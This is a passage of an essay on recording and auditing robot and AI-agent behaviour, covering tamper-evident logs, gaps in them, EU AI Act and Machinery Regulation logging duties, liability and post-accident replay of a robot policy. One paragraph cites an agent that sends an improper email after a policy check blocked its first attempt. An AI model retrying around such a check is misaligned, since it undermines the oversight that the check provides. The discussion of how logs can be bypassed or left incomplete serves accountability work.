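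Publishing costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain. For a robot that records five events a second for four hours a day, that comes to about $600 a year. Publishing after every 1,000 events would cut this to about $60, but would leave up to 200 seconds of the log exposed instead of 20.

Someone who took control of the robot just after the pan fell could rewrite everything recorded since the last summary, which could include the accident. A recorder should therefore publish a summary as soon as its accident trigger fires.

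A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. A robot's manufacturer and its buyers could name an independent time-stamping service in the sales contract, which would probably be simpler and cheaper than using a blockchain.

### What a sealed log can leave out

Hashes protect only the entries a recorder receives. If an event never reaches the recorder, the hash chain shows no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they don't aim for completeness. Their system can detect a missing batch, because the next summary refers to it, but not an event that someone kept out of a batch from the start.

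Accidental gaps are likely too. NovaFabric, another recorder for software agents, signs and timestamps its records, but by default an error in the recorder doesn't stop the agent (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). The finished record may therefore be authentic but incomplete. The ethical black box has the same weakness, because a recorder that can't affect the robot can't stop it when recording fails.

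Numbering images at the camera would expose many of these gaps, but only if the operator can't renumber the images before they reach the recorder.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that passes events to the recorder inside protected hardware, so that an outsider could verify that nobody had modified the program. They haven't built this. The design would make the recorder harder to bypass, but a stolen hardware key or a signal that travelled by another route could still defeat it. It also wouldn't correct for a greasy lens, because the log would preserve the bad image unchanged.

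### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match, only for remote biometric identification. A robot's manufacturer would have to work out which events qualify.

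Article 19 requires providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty and also requires them to monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents. The Act doesn't count people who use AI only for personal purposes as deployers, so the owner at the stove would have none of these duties, but a care home with the same robot could have them.

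Six months would be a reasonable time to keep most event logs, but far too long to keep activations. The Act does not require storing input images or the residual stream. If the stove robot worked four hours a day, its uncompressed input images would take up about 2 TB over six months, and its residual stream would take up about 960 TB.

These articles don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

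Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the regulation's recitals apply this test to each type and model. A manufacturer that updates its robot's policy every week will have to decide whether any update is a significant change.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection, but assessors may still look for it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into specific checks, including one that the system records its actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs. It classes this as a procedural check, not a test of the system's behaviour. A company might pass by showing that it has such a log, even if nobody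 has tried to reconstruct an accident from it.

Article 73 may be more useful for replay than the logging rules. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate it. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives a robot's provider good reason to preserve the policy's weights and software exactly as they were at the time of the incident.

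### Separate rules for machines and vehicles

Many robots will come under different rules. In the same 2026 regulation, the European Union moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, does not apply directly.

The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 12, as well as Article 19 on keeping logs and Article 73 on serious incidents, but Article 26 isn't on the list. A care home whose robot counts as machinery may therefore have no equivalent duty to keep logs for six months, unless the Commission or another law creates one. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, points out that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

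The Machinery Regulation also has a logging rule, due to apply from 20 January 2027, for certain autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve. Their control systems must be able to record data on the "safety-related decision-making process" of software that performs a safety function, and the data must remain available for one year. Of these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a record of a machine's reasoning state.

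The rule falls well short of requiring manufacturers to save activations. It doesn't define the data in technical terms, so a manufacturer could argue that recording sensor readings, a threshold and the resulting decision is enough. It also concerns safety software, such as a program that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. A control policy that picks up pans might not qualify, even though a bad grasp can hurt someone. The regulation also exempts many household appliances, so a domestic robot may come under other product rules.

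The AI Act treats cars much as it now treats machinery, leaving most requirements to vehicle law. The mandatory records are therefore the ones kept by event data recorders and data storage systems for automated driving (DSSADs).

None of these laws requires a robot or a car to save activations. They also don't clearly require a robot to save the exact image its policy received, which an investigator would need to recompute the activations.

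International expert guidance from July 2026 lists auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. The guidance is voluntary, but it goes further than the law by recommending that developers log "reasoning traces", which cover rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, as well as inputs, tool calls and outputs. It also warns that logs can contain sensitive data and need their own protection.

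Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder to log the action a model proposes, but not its reasoning. They argue that reasoning takes different forms in different models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

### Deciding who pays

The owner with the injured foot may not need to know what happened inside the network. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It allows a court to presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A video of the robot dropping the pan and a record of the command might be enough to decide the case.

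External records can also show how several parties contributed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an improper email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt. A log of only the final email would omit the blocked attempt and the human approval that followed. The robot at the stove might likewise have failed twice to grasp the pan before a remote operator told it to try again. A log of commands, retries and approvals would show this sequence, but the robot's activations probably wouldn't.

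Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can establish a legal fact only if it identifies the relevant kind of event and the relation that matters. For example, a log that shows when the gripper closed can't establish whether the owner could have stopped it. It would also need to show whether the stop control was working and how much time the owner had. Making the log tamper-evident wouldn't supply that information.

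Janssen has planned an experiment in which three groups of experts would try to answer such questions, one from plain logs, one from logs that show how events are connected, and one from logs that also label events by legal category. He doesn't yet report results. His argument is persuasive for questions about permission and timing, where we can say in advance which fields the answer depends on. He acknowledges that his criterion doesn't cover a model's internal state.

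There is also good reason to keep questions of blame separate from questions of safety. In aviation, investigators collect evidence to prevent future accidents, and the rules restrict its use in legal claims so that people will speak openly. Similarly, a robot manufacturer could hand over command logs in a lawsuit but share internal data only with a safety investigator. This would also limit how many people could see what the robot recorded in its owner's home.

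### Finding out what to fix

External records are less useful to the engineer who has to prevent the next dropped pan. In some self-driving cars, separate programs recognise objects and plan the route, which makes an error easier to locate. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner then pulled the car over instead of keeping it where it was. If one program passes its classification to another as readable data, a recorder can save it.

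OpenVLA passes information about the handle and the decision to close the gripper through the same layers, so it has no such boundary. Its only readable output is the action.

The engineer could still learn something without looking inside the network, for instance by giving the policy edited copies of the recorded image with the handle a few centimetres nearer or farther away. If the gripper closed at the same time regardless of the handle's position, the policy probably wasn't using that position to decide when to close. If the closing point moved with the handle but always fell short by the same distance, a consistent error in locating the handle would be more likely, although a tendency to close slightly too early could produce the same pattern.

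These experiments require the original image, the exact version of the policy and a way to run it, none of which a conventional event recorder has to keep.
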